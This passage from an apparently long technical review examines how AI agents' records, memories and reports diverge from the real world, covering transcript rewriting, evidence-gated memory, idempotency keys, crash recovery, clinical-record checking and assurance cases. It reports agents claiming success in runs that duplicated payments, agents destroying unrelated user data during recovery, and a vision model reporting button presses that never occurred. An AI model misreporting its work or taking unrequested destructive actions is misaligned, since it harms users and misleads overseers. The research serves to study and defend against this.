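The second column rises quickly because a single missing fact stops a change. With four independent facts, the expected share at the 20% level is $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%, close to the 55.5% they observed. When the facts came from a shared service and disappeared together, the share fell to about 20%. All the held changes went through once the facts were available again.

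The prototype allowed no hazardous changes in these runs or in a separate set of 29 prepared cases, but its developers wrote both the hazards and the rules. The delay caused by holding changes is the more useful result. An operator whose databases are often unavailable will have to make them more reliable or accept long delays.

### When the history and the recorded state disagree

Other software often edits an agent's transcript. It may shorten a long history, remove failed steps, or prepare a handover to another agent. It is tempting to remove the mistakes from the transcript. Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when the history looks clean but the recorded state, which they call "the world", still contains the error.

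In their grid test, an agent might fill in a meal or a venue for each square of a weekly plan. The team saved 319 situations in which an agent was about two-thirds of the way through and had entered a wrong value. They restored each situation four times, with the wrong value still in the grid and a different version of the history each time. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from there for up to 24 more steps. The score is the share of the next few unfinished or wrong squares that held the right value at the end.

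| History given to the new agent | Squares correct |
|---|---|
| Unedited, with the wrong entry visible | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a truthful note that names the error and gives the correct value | 65.8% |
| Wrong entry rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The last two versions both contain the correct value, but one helped and the other did harm. Measured against the matching control, the difference between them is

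$$(65.8 - 50.6) - (43.7 - 50.1) = 21.6 \text{ points}.$$

The rewritten history would have helped if agents simply copied correct values they could see. One possible explanation is that the rewritten history makes the square look finished, so the agent doesn't return to it. But about two-thirds of the loss came from other squares, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part.

The gain from the truthful note is less surprising, since the note contains the answer. Most of the improvement was in the square the note named. A real system often won't have the correct value, so it couldn't write such a note. The note was also a user message, while the rewritten value appeared in the agent's own action, and models may treat the two differently regardless of accuracy. The loss from the rewritten history is the more practical finding, because software that cleans up a history could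 easily cause it.

The team's other experiment also changes the recorded state. In 65 AppWorld tasks, they stopped the agent just after it wrote to the database. They then set the database to its state before or after the write, and gave the agent either the original success receipt or a failure message, which could be true or false. The same two models continued from there. The table shows how often they completed the whole task.

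| | Receipt reports success | Receipt reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The write is missing from the database | 28% | 45% |
| The write is in the database | 49% | 38% |

Agents did best when the receipt was true. A false success receipt lowered scores by 17 points, because the agent often built on a change that hadn't been made. A false failure receipt lowered scores by 10 points and led agents to repeat writes. In the 40 tasks where the write had added a row, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of attempts after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a true success receipt.

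The same pattern appeared clearly in six of the eight models the team tested. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, showed no clear effect and repeated the write more than half the time regardless of the receipt's content. Some of the difference may come from the wording, because the failure message also included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success receipts were often a bare confirmation.

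Neither experiment tested a real product for shortening histories, but they suggest that such software should keep an error in the history until someone has corrected it in the recorded state.

### Accepting updates only with evidence

On a long task, the full history can become too large for a model to use well, so the software carries forward a short summary with entries such as "cause found" or "fix verified". EG-VAR never raises the grade of a stored guess, and these entries need a similar rule. In one design, the model proposes an update and an ordinary program, the *controller*, decides whether to record it. For example, the controller could refuse to mark a fix as "verified" unless the proposal cites a passing test of the current version of the code.

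Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) built part of this in *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*. Their summary contains constraints, facts, hypotheses and pieces of work, each of which is open, blocked or completed. After each step, the model proposes only the changes to the summary, along with its next action. The controller checks that any cited evidence exists in an archive of past actions and results, and that the change of status is permitted. It doesn't check whether the evidence supports the entry, so a model could cite an irrelevant file and still mark the work as completed.

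The archive also lets an agent recheck its earlier conclusions. Suppose an agent inspects a setting at step 6, decides that the setting causes a bug, and marks the work as completed. If a test fails at step 24, the controller can retrieve the original observation from step 6, so the agent can reconsider its diagnosis instead of relying on its own summary.

Zheng and colleagues compared this with a version that recovered evidence only for current facts and unfinished work. They tested both on 150 real software problems, with three attempts at each using a DeepSeek model. Also recovering evidence for completed work raised the success rate from 80.0% to 86.9% at the same cost. An agent that kept its entire history solved 68.0% and used about eight times as much text. The result supports keeping old evidence available to recover, but the comparison doesn't measure the benefit of a stricter check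 on new entries.

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Decision*, describe a stricter design for answering questions from video, audio and web pages. At the start, the agent lists the facts it needs. A critic then judges each new observation, and an ordinary program records what the critic accepts. The agent may answer only if

$$\text{no required fact is missing} \;\land\; \text{every value is filled in} \;\land\; \text{no conflict remains}.$$

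If the system can't meet these conditions and has no useful action left, it reports that the evidence is insufficient. But after too many failed attempts to finish, it returns its best answer anyway and marks that answer as forced. The same language model acts as both planner and critic, so the critic may repeat the planner's misreading. The system answered 81.4% of 360 questions correctly, compared with 79.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. This compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the record of evidence contributed.

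Some updates are wrong because of who proposed them. He and Yu (2026), in *The Cognitive Continuity Test*, consider two proposals that would leave an agent with the same memory, one from a person with authority over the agent and the other from someone the rules exclude. Comparing the memory before and after cannot distinguish the proposals, so the checker also needs to know who made each one and on what evidence.

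He and Yu's checker returns "valid", "invalid" or "indeterminate", which correspond to accept, reject and hold. To change a belief, the agent needs evidence that concerns that belief and matches its new value and stated confidence. Missing evidence makes the update indeterminate, and contradictory evidence makes it invalid.

The checker gave the expected verdict on all 576 updates in the main test. A method that only compared the old and new state for similarity accepted 60% of the invalid updates, and one that only checked where the state came from accepted 80%. A program generated both the updates and the right answers from the same rules that the checker applies, so the perfect score shows that the code follows its specification. He and Yu didn't test the checker on a real agent, and the two simpler methods lacked information that the checker had.

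### Retrying without doing it twice

After a timeout, an agent can often, but not always, tell from the list of payments whether a payment went through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this in 25,930 runs using nine recent models and simulated services for billing, email, posts and similar work. The figures below are for the strongest models, which had instructions to perform every action exactly once.

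| What really happened | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The action finished, but the reply was lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The request was still on its way | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% |

In the first case, the agent can find the payment by checking the list, and good models nearly always checked. Weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of such runs. In the second case, the agent checks the list, finds no payment, and sends the request again. Both payments then arrive.

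Li proves that no amount of checking can solve the second case completely. Compare a request that will never arrive with one that will arrive late. Until the late one arrives, every lookup gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes the task must at some point resend the lost request, and it will do the same when the original is merely late. Checking is enough only if the delay has a known limit. If a request can take at most $\Delta$ to arrive and new payments appear in the list after at most $\lambda$, an agent that sent its request at time $t_0$ can safely decide at

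$$t_0 + \Delta + \lambda.$$

Few services publish such a limit. When delays varied widely, waiting even an hour per run worked less well than the standard remedy, an *idempotency key*, which is a unique label that the agent attaches to an operation. The service carries out the operation only once per label and returns the original result for any repeat.

When Li made every service accept keys, the agents attached them in 98% of runs without further prompting, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first attempt or changed it for the retry. When a program attached the keys automatically, 99% of runs completed the task with no duplicate. The agents rarely noticed their own duplicates, and they reported success in 90% of the runs that contained one.

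Preventing duplicates doesn't guarantee that the work gets finished. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, interrupted a system that combines keys with a log of intended actions and a program that compares the log with the outside service. The full system repeated none of 200 actions after a crash, while each simpler version repeated 117. Removing a component connected to the log cut successful recoveries from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300. It also left "orphaned" effects, changes the system had lost track of, in all 170 cases where Xu checked for them.

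### Half-finished work

A program crash can interrupt an agent's work even when the network is working. Many agents write a short program that makes several changes in a row, such as adding a product to a basket, saving an address and placing the order. If the program crashes at the third change, the first two remain. The agent then usually rewrites the program and runs it from the start.

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, looked for such crashes in recorded AppWorld runs. They replayed a sample and compared the database before the crash, after it, and at the end of the run. Of 143 cases in which some changes had gone through and the outcome was clear, 30 ended with lasting harm caused during the recovery. After correcting for how they drew the sample, they estimate a rate of 24.6%, with a plausible range of 16 to 34%.

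Twenty of the 30 were duplicates. In four, the agent destroyed something unrelated to the task, such as emptying a basket the user had filled earlier. In the other six, it did something new and wrong, such as ordering the wrong product. The agent repaired none of the 30. Nearly all the cases come from one shopping app, and a single small model, gpt-oss-20b, accounts for more than half of them, so the rate may be quite different for other apps and models. Some of the wrong orders might also have happened without a crash.

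Keys helped much less here than in Li's tests. In a pilot with 17 cases, gpt-oss-20b had to give every operation a key, and the keys made no clear difference to the amount of harm. When the model rewrote its program, it usually gave the same operation a new key, so the service treated it as a new operation. Li's agents were mostly retrying a single call, which is easier to recognise as the same operation. Li also tested stronger models.

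The software could instead derive the label from the content of the call, so that two identical calls count as one. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that this would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 cases. But it would also have matched necessary writes in 30 cases, for example when an agent had emptied the basket and needed to add the same product again. No label can prevent a wrong order the first time the agent places it.

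A more thorough solution is to hold back all changes until the whole program has run without error. An ordinary database can do this for its own records, but it can't take back an email the program has sent. Trofimov and Novikov suggested this approach but didn't test it.

### Undoing a change

To undo half-finished work, the agent has to know exactly which changes went through. If it guesses, the clean-up can do as much harm as the crash, as with the emptied baskets. Even a correct reversal may come too late to prevent harm. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it, because the customer had still paid twice until the refund.

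Restoring a backup can cause a similar problem. Suppose the shop's system crashes at 9:30 and its operators restore the agent's memory from 9:00. Its memory no longer includes a refund the agent paid at 9:10, so the agent may pay it again. He and Yu therefore require the system to replay every accepted change since the backup before the agent may act. They specify this step but haven't built or tested it. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks, and call rollback "the rarest capability".

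### Conclusions that lapse

A conclusion can be correct when the system records it and stop applying later. If an engineer changes the cooling plate's channels again next month, the old temperature result is still a true record of the earlier design, but it is no longer evidence about the current one. Wang and colleagues therefore keep an unchanging record of what happened and separately mark each result as currently valid, invalid or unresolved.

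To keep the second fact up to date, a program follows the dependencies from whatever has changed. The mesh depends on the geometry, the simulation on the mesh, and the temperature result on the simulation, so a new geometry invalidates all three. The program can't always determine whether one item depends on another. Let $D$ be everything it can reach through confirmed dependencies, and $P$ everything it can reach through confirmed or uncertain ones. The results in $D$ are invalid, and those in $P$ but not in $D$ are unresolved until somebody checks them.

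Wang and colleagues tested this by hiding some of the dependencies from the program. With 40% hidden, treating uncertain dependencies as absent missed 62% of the affected results. Treating them all as real missed none and wrongly included only about one result in every 12 runs. Marking results as unresolved avoided both errors but left about three per run for someone to examine. In this test, treating every uncertain dependency as real was almost as accurate and needed no extra investigation. That may be because most of the uncertain dependencies were real ones that the test had hidden. In a system where most of them turn out not to matter, the same assumption would make engineers repeat many simulations unnecessarily.

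## When the record is wrong about the world

When an engineer edits the design of the cooling plate, a program can work out which test results no longer apply, because the edit changes a record. But no record changes when a patient stops taking a tablet at home, so the program has no change to trace. An agent could then list the tablet as a current medicine, and its claim could pass every check against the record. The fault is in the world link, which joins the recorded state to the facts it describes. Medicine has unusually good evidence on how this link fails, because researchers have compared health records with films of ward rounds, observers' checklists and patients' accounts.

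### How records and facts come apart

Sometimes a person writes down the wrong thing. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (*Lost in transcription*, 2025) filmed 135 surgical ward rounds in two Australian hospitals and compared the conversations with the junior doctors' notes.

| Said at the bedside | Written in the notes |
|---|---|
| The stomach tube drained 100 mL and the abdominal drain 20 mL | 600 mL and 280 mL |
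| The urinary drain should come out, because it could cause an infection | Catheter and drain to stay in |
| The patient still feels nauseous | "Denies nausea or vomiting" |

Clinicians rated 1,230 points in these conversations as important to the patient's care. The notes contradicted 50 of them (4.1%).

Omissions from the notes were much more common, affecting 348 of the important points (28.3%). Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% between junior doctors. Everyone knew about the camera, so ordinary notes may well be worse.

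*Patient characteristics and health system encounters of decedents not marked deceased* (Sanz Vidorreta, Dudley and colleagues, 2024) compared the records of seriously ill patients in one Californian health system with the state's death file. Of 3,596 patients who had died, the system still listed 676 (19%) as alive. After their deaths, it received refill requests for 146 of their medicines, and staff authorised 88. The researchers read 71 of these records closely. In 23 of them, a note or document elsewhere in the record indicated the death, which a program that read only the status field would have missed. Staff had sometimes already phoned the family with condolences.

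A value can also be right at first and then go out of date. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care* (Bell, Delbanco and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of patients at three US health systems about mistakes in their doctors' notes. One patient had been sober for six years, but the record still described social drinking, and new doctors believed it. Others found medicines they no longer took on their medication lists.

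Some entries are accurate but describe another person or another part of the body. Bell and colleagues classified 356 descriptions of very serious mistakes. In 23 (6.5%), the notes concerned the wrong patient, and in 12 (3.4%) they confused left and right. One patient reported a plan to change their medication because of someone else's laboratory results. An agent checking that plan would find a real result that supported the change.

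A field in a record may also be only a proxy for what matters. An entry such as "lungs clear" implies that a doctor listened to the patient's chest, but American payment rules have long rewarded doctors for documenting examinations, and software often fills in standard text. In *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019), observers followed nine trainee emergency doctors through 180 patient visits and confirmed only 53.2% of the documented examinations that they could have seen or heard.

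The errors were concentrated in examinations unrelated to the patient's main problem. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, the observers failed to confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, but 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The examination fields were therefore fairly reliable for the main problem but nearly useless for counting ear examinations.

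In engineering, a simulation can differ from the physical part. Suppose the new cooling plate passes its simulated test at 39.4 °C with channels 1.6 mm wide, but a worn cutter leaves the real channels 1.5 mm wide. If the channels are much deeper than they are wide and the coolant flows smoothly, the flow at a given pressure varies with the cube of the width:

$$\left(\frac{1.5}{1.6}\right)^3 \approx 0.82$$

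The real plate gets about 18% less coolant, which could easily use up its margin of 0.6 °C. The simulation is still correct about the design, and running it again won't reveal the worn cutter.

### Agreement with the chart and truth about the patient

A hospital might have a language model summarise a patient's stay and a second program check the summary against the patient's chart. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) builds and tests such a checker. It works like a citation checker with an LLM judge, but finds its own evidence by searching the chart for up to 50 facts related to each statement. In one summary, a patient had needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. According to the chart, staff had inserted the tube for a procedure, so VeriFact marked the statement as not supported.

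The team used the charts of 100 patients and had three clinicians label each of 13,290 statements. The table shows the results for summaries written by a language model.

| | Whole sentences | Single claims |
|---|---|---|
| VeriFact agrees with the clinicians' combined label | 92.7% | 88.8% |
| Individual clinicians agree with each other | 84.7% | 88.5% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task, but the comparison favours VeriFact. It was compared with a combined label, which evens out individual mistakes, while clinicians were compared with each other, so the mistakes of both counted. The clinicians also disagreed most about the statements a hospital would most want to catch, with agreement falling to about a third when at least one of them had marked a statement as not supported.

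All these figures measure agreement with the chart. VeriFact treats the chart as true and as containing everything known about the patient, which Chung and colleagues list as a limitation. If a doctor corrects a mistake in a new note, the old note stays in the chart, and VeriFact may still retrieve it as support.

| | True of the patient | False of the patient |
|---|---|---|
| **The chart supports it** | The patient had gallstones, and a scan report describes them | The patient had no nausea, because the note wrongly reads "denies nausea" |
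| **The chart doesn't support it** | The patient told the doctor about a symptom that nobody wrote down | The model invented an operation |

VeriFact can check whether the chart supports a statement (the rows of this table) but not whether the statement is true (the columns). Chung and colleagues used it on summaries that the patients' own doctors had written. The available chart didn't support many of the statements, because the doctors had talked to the patients and read notes from other wards that weren't in the researchers' data. A hospital that deleted every unsupported statement would raise its score but might lose information that only the doctor had.

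The ward-round films show how far the two measurements can diverge. The notes included 882 of the important points, 832 of them correctly. A summary that copied all 882 faithfully would agree with the chart 100% of the time. Compared with what people said at the bedside, its accuracy would be

$$\frac{832}{882} = 94.3\%,$$

and it would correctly report only 832 of the 1,230 important points, or 67.6%. VeriFact doesn't look for omissions, so it would find nothing wrong. (The conversation isn't the final truth either, because a nurse may have misread the drain.)

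The overall rate of errors in charts is harder to estimate. In Bell and colleagues' survey, 21.1% of the 22,889 patients who had read their notes reported what they thought was a mistake, and about two in five of those patients considered it serious. Nobody compared these reports with the charts, and only 21.7% of the invited patients responded. The survey also counted patients, while VeriFact counted statements, so their figures can't be combined into one error rate. Among patients who worked in health care, 30.9% reported mistakes, compared with 19.4% of other patients, which suggests that other patients overlook some.

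An agent can avoid part of the problem by making claims about the record instead of the world. For example, "The medication list of 3 May includes warfarin" is true if the agent has read the list correctly, while "The patient takes warfarin" also requires the list to be right.

### When people contradict the record

Patients who notice a mistake can't always get it corrected. One told Bell and colleagues about repeated attempts to fix an entry that was "STILL wrong".

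The Horizon scandal in Britain shows how much harm an institution can do by trusting its records over the people they concern. Horizon, a computer system supplied by Fujitsu, kept the accounts of local Post Office branches. When a branch had less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible. Courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting. In 2019, the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing. Parliament passed a law in 2024 to overturn convictions as a group.

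A program that checked the accusations against Horizon's figures would have found them fully supported. The sub-postmasters had counted the cash themselves, but they had little access to the internal data that might have explained why their counts differed from Horizon's.

### What signatures and proofs establish

Cryptography can show where a record came from and whether anyone has changed it since. The table uses a blood-test result as an example.

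| Method | How it works | What it establishes | An error it can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | A program calculates a short fingerprint from the file's contents | The file is identical to the one that produced this fingerprint | A technician typed the wrong value |
| Digital signature | The laboratory signs the file with a secret key | Someone with the laboratory's key approved this file | The tube contained another patient's blood |
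| Web-session proof | An independent notary takes part in the encrypted connection | The laboratory's server sent this result | The server sent a wrong result |
| Trusted hardware | A protected part of a chip identifies the program it is running | The stated program produced this output | The program received a reading from a faulty instrument |

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) uses such methods to guard against a dishonest *host*, the person or company whose computer runs an agent. A host could swap the model for a cheaper one, edit what a tool returned, or write an answer and attribute it to the agent. The paper's system gives each agent an identity document that lists its model, its tools and the proof required for each. Anyone who receives the agent's output can check the proofs against this document.

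A web-session proof works as follows:

1. The host and a notary jointly open an encrypted connection to a server, such as the one that runs the model. Neither can complete the connection alone.
2. The host sends the request and reads the reply. The notary handles only encrypted data and can't read either.
3. The notary signs a commitment to the whole exchange, which prevents the host from changing it later.
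4. The host reveals the relevant parts to whoever is checking and keeps the rest hidden, including its password for the service.

Grigor and colleagues used this in a trading agent that asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to buy or sell. The agent gets its market data through a proxy, a relay program running on trusted hardware. Trading decisions averaged 5.8 seconds with web-session proofs, compared with 4.2 seconds when the model's answers also came through the proxy. The delay grew with the length of the conversation, and by the 32nd message, a reply with a proof took about two to eight times as long as one without.

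The guarantee assumes that every outside service works as specified. If a fault makes the price service return the wrong price, the agent can make a bad trade even though all its proofs are valid. A web-session proof shows only that the model provider's server sent the answer, so readers have to trust the provider about which model wrote it. A dishonest host could still present an old proof as new, or show only the results it likes.

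Ren describes the remaining risk in such systems as "wrong-but-attested", and EG-VAR also has to trust its source tables.

These methods still help when a record is wrong. An investigator can use a signature to find out whom to ask about an entry, and a stored hash to detect a later alteration, such as a secret change to a branch's accounts. But if a bug corrupts a total before the system signs it, the signature will still be valid.

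### How quickly evidence goes out of date

Suppose a fact changes at random once in 30 days on average. Assume also that a change is equally likely at any moment, however long ago the last one was, and that the fact never changes back. If somebody correctly observed the fact $t$ days ago, the probability that it is still the same is

$$P(t) = e^{-t/30}.$$

For a three-day-old value, this is $e^{-0.1}$, or 0.905. If an agent relies on ten such facts, all three days old and all changing independently, the probability that every one is still the same is

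$$\left(e^{-0.1}\right)^{10} = e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

Each fact looks fairly safe, but at least one of the ten has probably changed.

An operator can use the same formula to set an *expiry time*, after which the agent must get a new observation. To have a probability of at least $p$ that all $n$ facts are still current, the maximum age is

$$T = -\frac{30}{n}\ln p \text{ days}.$$

With $p = 0.95$, a single fact expires after about a day and a half, and a set of ten facts expires in less than four hours.

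These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. A patient's medicines often change together, for example on entering or leaving hospital. If all ten facts changed at the same moment, the probability would be 0.905 instead of 0.37. Facts also change at different rates. A patient's potassium level can change within hours, while their blood group almost never changes, so using the same expiry time for both could leave a dangerously outdated potassium level in use or cause needless rechecks of the blood group.

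*Policy-Governed RAG* (Le Ray, 2025) includes such a validity period in an untested design for systems that answer from documents. The design also stores hashes of the sources, and Le Ray states that it does not guarantee truth.

An expiry time works only if it is counted from when somebody last observed the fact. If a doctor copies last week's examination into today's note, the old finding gets a new date. Some patients told Bell and colleagues that software had dated all their vaccinations or tests to the day they were born. Rereading an entry doesn't make it more current, and an expiry time can't correct a value that was wrong from the start.

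### Checking the record against the world

Businesses had to deal with inaccurate records long before they used AI agents. *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) uses the term *external consistency* for the match between a record and the real thing it represents. A program can check that the books balance, but it usually can't check external consistency by itself because it can't observe, for example, the stock in a warehouse.

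Clark and Wilson's main remedy for false records is to divide each transaction among several people. In a purchase, one person orders the goods, another records their arrival, and a third approves the payment. A false record then requires several people to make matching mistakes or conspire. They also call for procedures that confirm the data is valid, such as an audit that checks the books against the outside world.

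Dividing the work helps only if people make their mistakes independently. If two observers are each wrong 5% of the time, independently of each other, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. If half of each observer's errors come from a shared cause, such as a mislabelled tube, both are wrong in about 2.6% of cases, about ten times as many. Three agents that run on the same model and read the same chart may therefore be little better than one.

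Asking someone who can see the facts directly is more useful. In the telecom tests, the simulated customers could see whether their phones worked, which may be why agents there so rarely claimed success falsely. Patients can likewise spot errors in their own records. *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* (Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund, 2026) studied a feature that let patients in the Swedish region of Uppsala comment on their notes for staff to read. Of 1,655 meaningful comments, 590 (35.7%) concerned inaccuracies, such as "It's the left foot, not the right".

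Only 659 patients left such comments in about six years, in a region of roughly 400,000 people. Patients had to switch the feature on each time they logged in, and staff had no legal duty to read the comments. The feature disappeared at the end of 2021 when its software became obsolete. In *Errors, Omissions, and Offenses in the Health Record of Mental Health Care*, another Swedish study, about four in ten patients who had found an error or omission in their record reported doing nothing about it.

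*Reconciliation* compares separate records of the same fact. *Concordance of Death Information Between Two Health Systems Serving the Same Region* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) compared the deaths recorded by each of two neighbouring American health systems with those in a national file, for 904,581 patients who had used both systems. At least one of the three sources recorded a death for 19,691 patients, but all three did so for only 209.

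Disagreement between sources shows that at least one record is wrong or incomplete, but not which one. About 80% of the recorded deaths appeared in a single source. Requiring two sources to agree would discard all of these, but many are probably real, since hospitals often don't hear about deaths that happen elsewhere. Accepting any single source would probably mark some living people as dead. Of the 5,295 deaths in the national file, 449 (8.5%) were of patients who had a visit more than a year after their supposed date of death. Some of these may come from linking two different people's records.

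The Californian study found one such mistake. Its researchers matched 677 supposedly living patients to the death file by name, sex and date of birth. One of them had 317 contacts with the health system after the recorded date of death and turned out to be alive. The researchers then reviewed a random sample of 71 of the other 676 and found nobody alive. However, finding no errors in a sample of this size is still compatible with an error rate of about 4%, which would mean nearly 30 living patients among the 676.

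When records disagree, the surest way to settle the matter is to check the thing they describe. *GAMMA* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of check into the memory of a simulated robot arm. A language model that can read images takes a short series of camera frames and proposes a memory entry, such as "completed: press the first button". A separate program locates the objects in those frames. If the button is still visible in every frame, the system holds back the entry and the robot keeps trying. When the button disappears under the gripper, the system accepts the entry and the robot moves on.

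Without this check, success fell from 84.4% to 56.7% on one button-pressing task and from 35.6% to 13.1% on another. Liu and colleagues found that the model tended to report a press when presses usually happen, whether or not the frames showed one.

The check still relies on indirect evidence, because a gripper covering the button shows that the arm reached it, not that the switch worked. The frames also came from a simulator, so the results don't show how well the check would work with glare, a dirty lens or a jammed button.

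Inspection costs time, so an operator has to choose when to use it. If the record is wrong with probability $q$, a mistake would cost $L$, and an inspection costs $c$ and reliably reveals the error, it is worth inspecting when

$$qL > c.$$

If one in 200 of the kettle shop's returns is an empty box and a wrong refund costs £40, the shop can justify spending up to 20p to open each box. A surgeon about to operate on a foot should look at the foot and ask the patient, even if the chart is almost always right.

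## Building an assurance argument from the evidence

Before the kettle shop lets its agent pay refunds unsupervised, someone has to decide whether the citation checks, gates, effect checks and inspections are together sufficient. An assurance case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that other people can examine it. Engineers have used such cases for more than fifty years. The case for one air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025).

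### The parts of a case

An assurance argument starts with one top-level claim about the system, such as "this agent refunds customers correctly". This claim is too broad to test directly, so the author splits it into sub-claims and keeps splitting until each one is specific enough for evidence to support it. At every split, the author explains why the upper claim follows from the lower ones.

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out a strict version of this method, in which sub-claims must establish the claim above them, not merely suggest it. That usually takes an extra *side-claim*. For example, if an author divides "the system is safe" into one sub-claim per hazard, those sub-claims establish safety only if the list of hazards is complete. The side-claim is that the list is complete, and it needs its own evidence.

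A *defeater* is a doubt that could overturn part of a case. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence is inadequate, from rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that the claim is false. For example, the tests of Agent-C's refund rule used only PayPal accounts, which undercuts them as evidence that the rule rejects invented gift cards. A customer's bank statement showing no refund would rebut the claim that the money arrived.

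The author has to refute each defeater, change the system, or openly accept the doubt as a small remaining risk. Small risks can add up, so ten unresolved warnings from a code checker might be acceptable when a hundred are not. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple score that counts resolved doubts, such as "7 out of 9", and notes that some researchers have criticised it. The score doesn't show how serious the two unresolved doubts are, and an author can raise it by listing doubts that are easy to resolve.

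### A small case for the refund agent

Suppose the shop's top claim is "When the shop owes a customer a refund, the customer receives the right amount within 14 days, and what the agent says about the refund is true."

| Sub-claim | Support | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A. The agent describes the refund policy correctly | Citation checks | The cited clause is real but doesn't support the sentence |
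| B. No refund runs unless the order's record meets the rules | A gate, with the final check inside the database | The formal rule omits a word of the policy |
| C. When the agent reports a refund, the database holds exactly one, for the right amount | Effect checks and idempotency keys | The checker expects the wrong amount |
| D. The money arrives in time | Independent observation: bank statements and a sample of customers | Customers who don't reply may have had more problems |
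| E. An order marked "returned" really came back | Independent observation: opening a sample of boxes | Staff open only the boxes that look suspicious |
| F. Every customer who is owed a refund gets one | Nothing yet | – |

Sub-claim F still has no supporting evidence because the other checks all start from the agent's actions or the database's contents. If the warehouse never scanned a parcel, or the agent wrongly turned a customer away, there is no refund to check. A nightly program that pays outstanding refunds would help only customers whose returns are on record. The shop could find the others by comparing the courier's list of deliveries with its own list of returns, and by having someone read a sample of refused requests. Until then, it should limit the top claim to refunds that it pays.

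The case also needs a side-claim that these six sub-claims cover everything that matters. They probably don't, since nothing in the table deals with stolen customer accounts, for example.

### From a measured fact to a useful claim

Bloomfield and Rushby separate what a piece of evidence is from what it means. A *measured claim* reports a result, such as "no rule was broken in the tests", while a *useful claim* is what the decision depends on, such as "customers are refunded correctly". The step from the measured claim to the useful claim needs its own justification.

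A case from the Second World War illustrates the danger of relying on a selected sample. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But planes with heavy engine damage hadn't returned, so the figures showed where a plane could be hit and survive. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armour where returning planes had fewer holes. A shop that checks only completed refunds has a similar problem, because its sample leaves out the customers its agent turned away.

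To argue from "no rule was broken" to "customers are refunded correctly", the shop would have to show that its rules match the policy, that the test customers behave like real ones, that a change that follows the rules is also correct, and that the records are accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' airline tests, 35 of 100 attempts included a wrong change, even though no rule-breaking change got past the gate.

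One way to weigh evidence $E$ for a claim $C$ is to ask how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby use a measure from wartime codebreaking, credited to I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

$$\text{weight} = \log_{10} \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$$

If a working gate blocks every refund that breaks the rules, the tests will find no broken rules whether or not customers are refunded correctly. The probability of that result is 1 in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the weight of evidence is zero. The result is good evidence that the gate works, but no evidence that customers are refunded correctly.

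Checking whether the money arrived gives stronger evidence. Suppose the shop picks 300 refunds at random and confirms that all 300 arrived. If one refund in 1,000 goes missing, the chance of this result is $0.999^{300}$, or 74%. If one in 50 goes missing, the chance is $0.98^{300}$, or 0.2%. The result is about 320 times as likely at the lower loss rate, which gives it a weight of 2.5.

Confidence in a system can be high after a weak test because it was already high before the test. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) model a software system that, under their assumed probabilities, is 98.5% likely to be correct before testing. Passing the tests raises this to 99.5%, but a faulty system would also pass 33% of the time because the method for judging the test results is poor. Checking first that the specification is clear enough to test cuts that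 figure to 13%.

### How much failure-free testing shows

With its full set of engineering rules, Wang and colleagues' industrial state machine committed none of 29 prepared hazardous changes. It rejected 22, put four on hold because a fact was missing, and sent three back because the official design had changed. A version that trusted the tools' success messages committed all 29. Adding version checks reduced this to 26, and isolating each new design until a final check reduced it to 22. Wang and colleagues state that the count of zero measures agreement with their own specification on a closed set of cases, and is not a safety probability.

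Even if the 29 cases had been a random sample of the hazards the system will face, the result would be weak evidence of a low failure rate. If the system lets through a share $p$ of hazardous changes, the chance of 29 successes in a row is $(1-p)^{29}$. The highest failure rate that still gives this result at least 5% of the time is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/29} \approx 0.098.$$

So with 95% confidence, the failure rate could be as high as 9.8%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes

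$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 3{,}000$$

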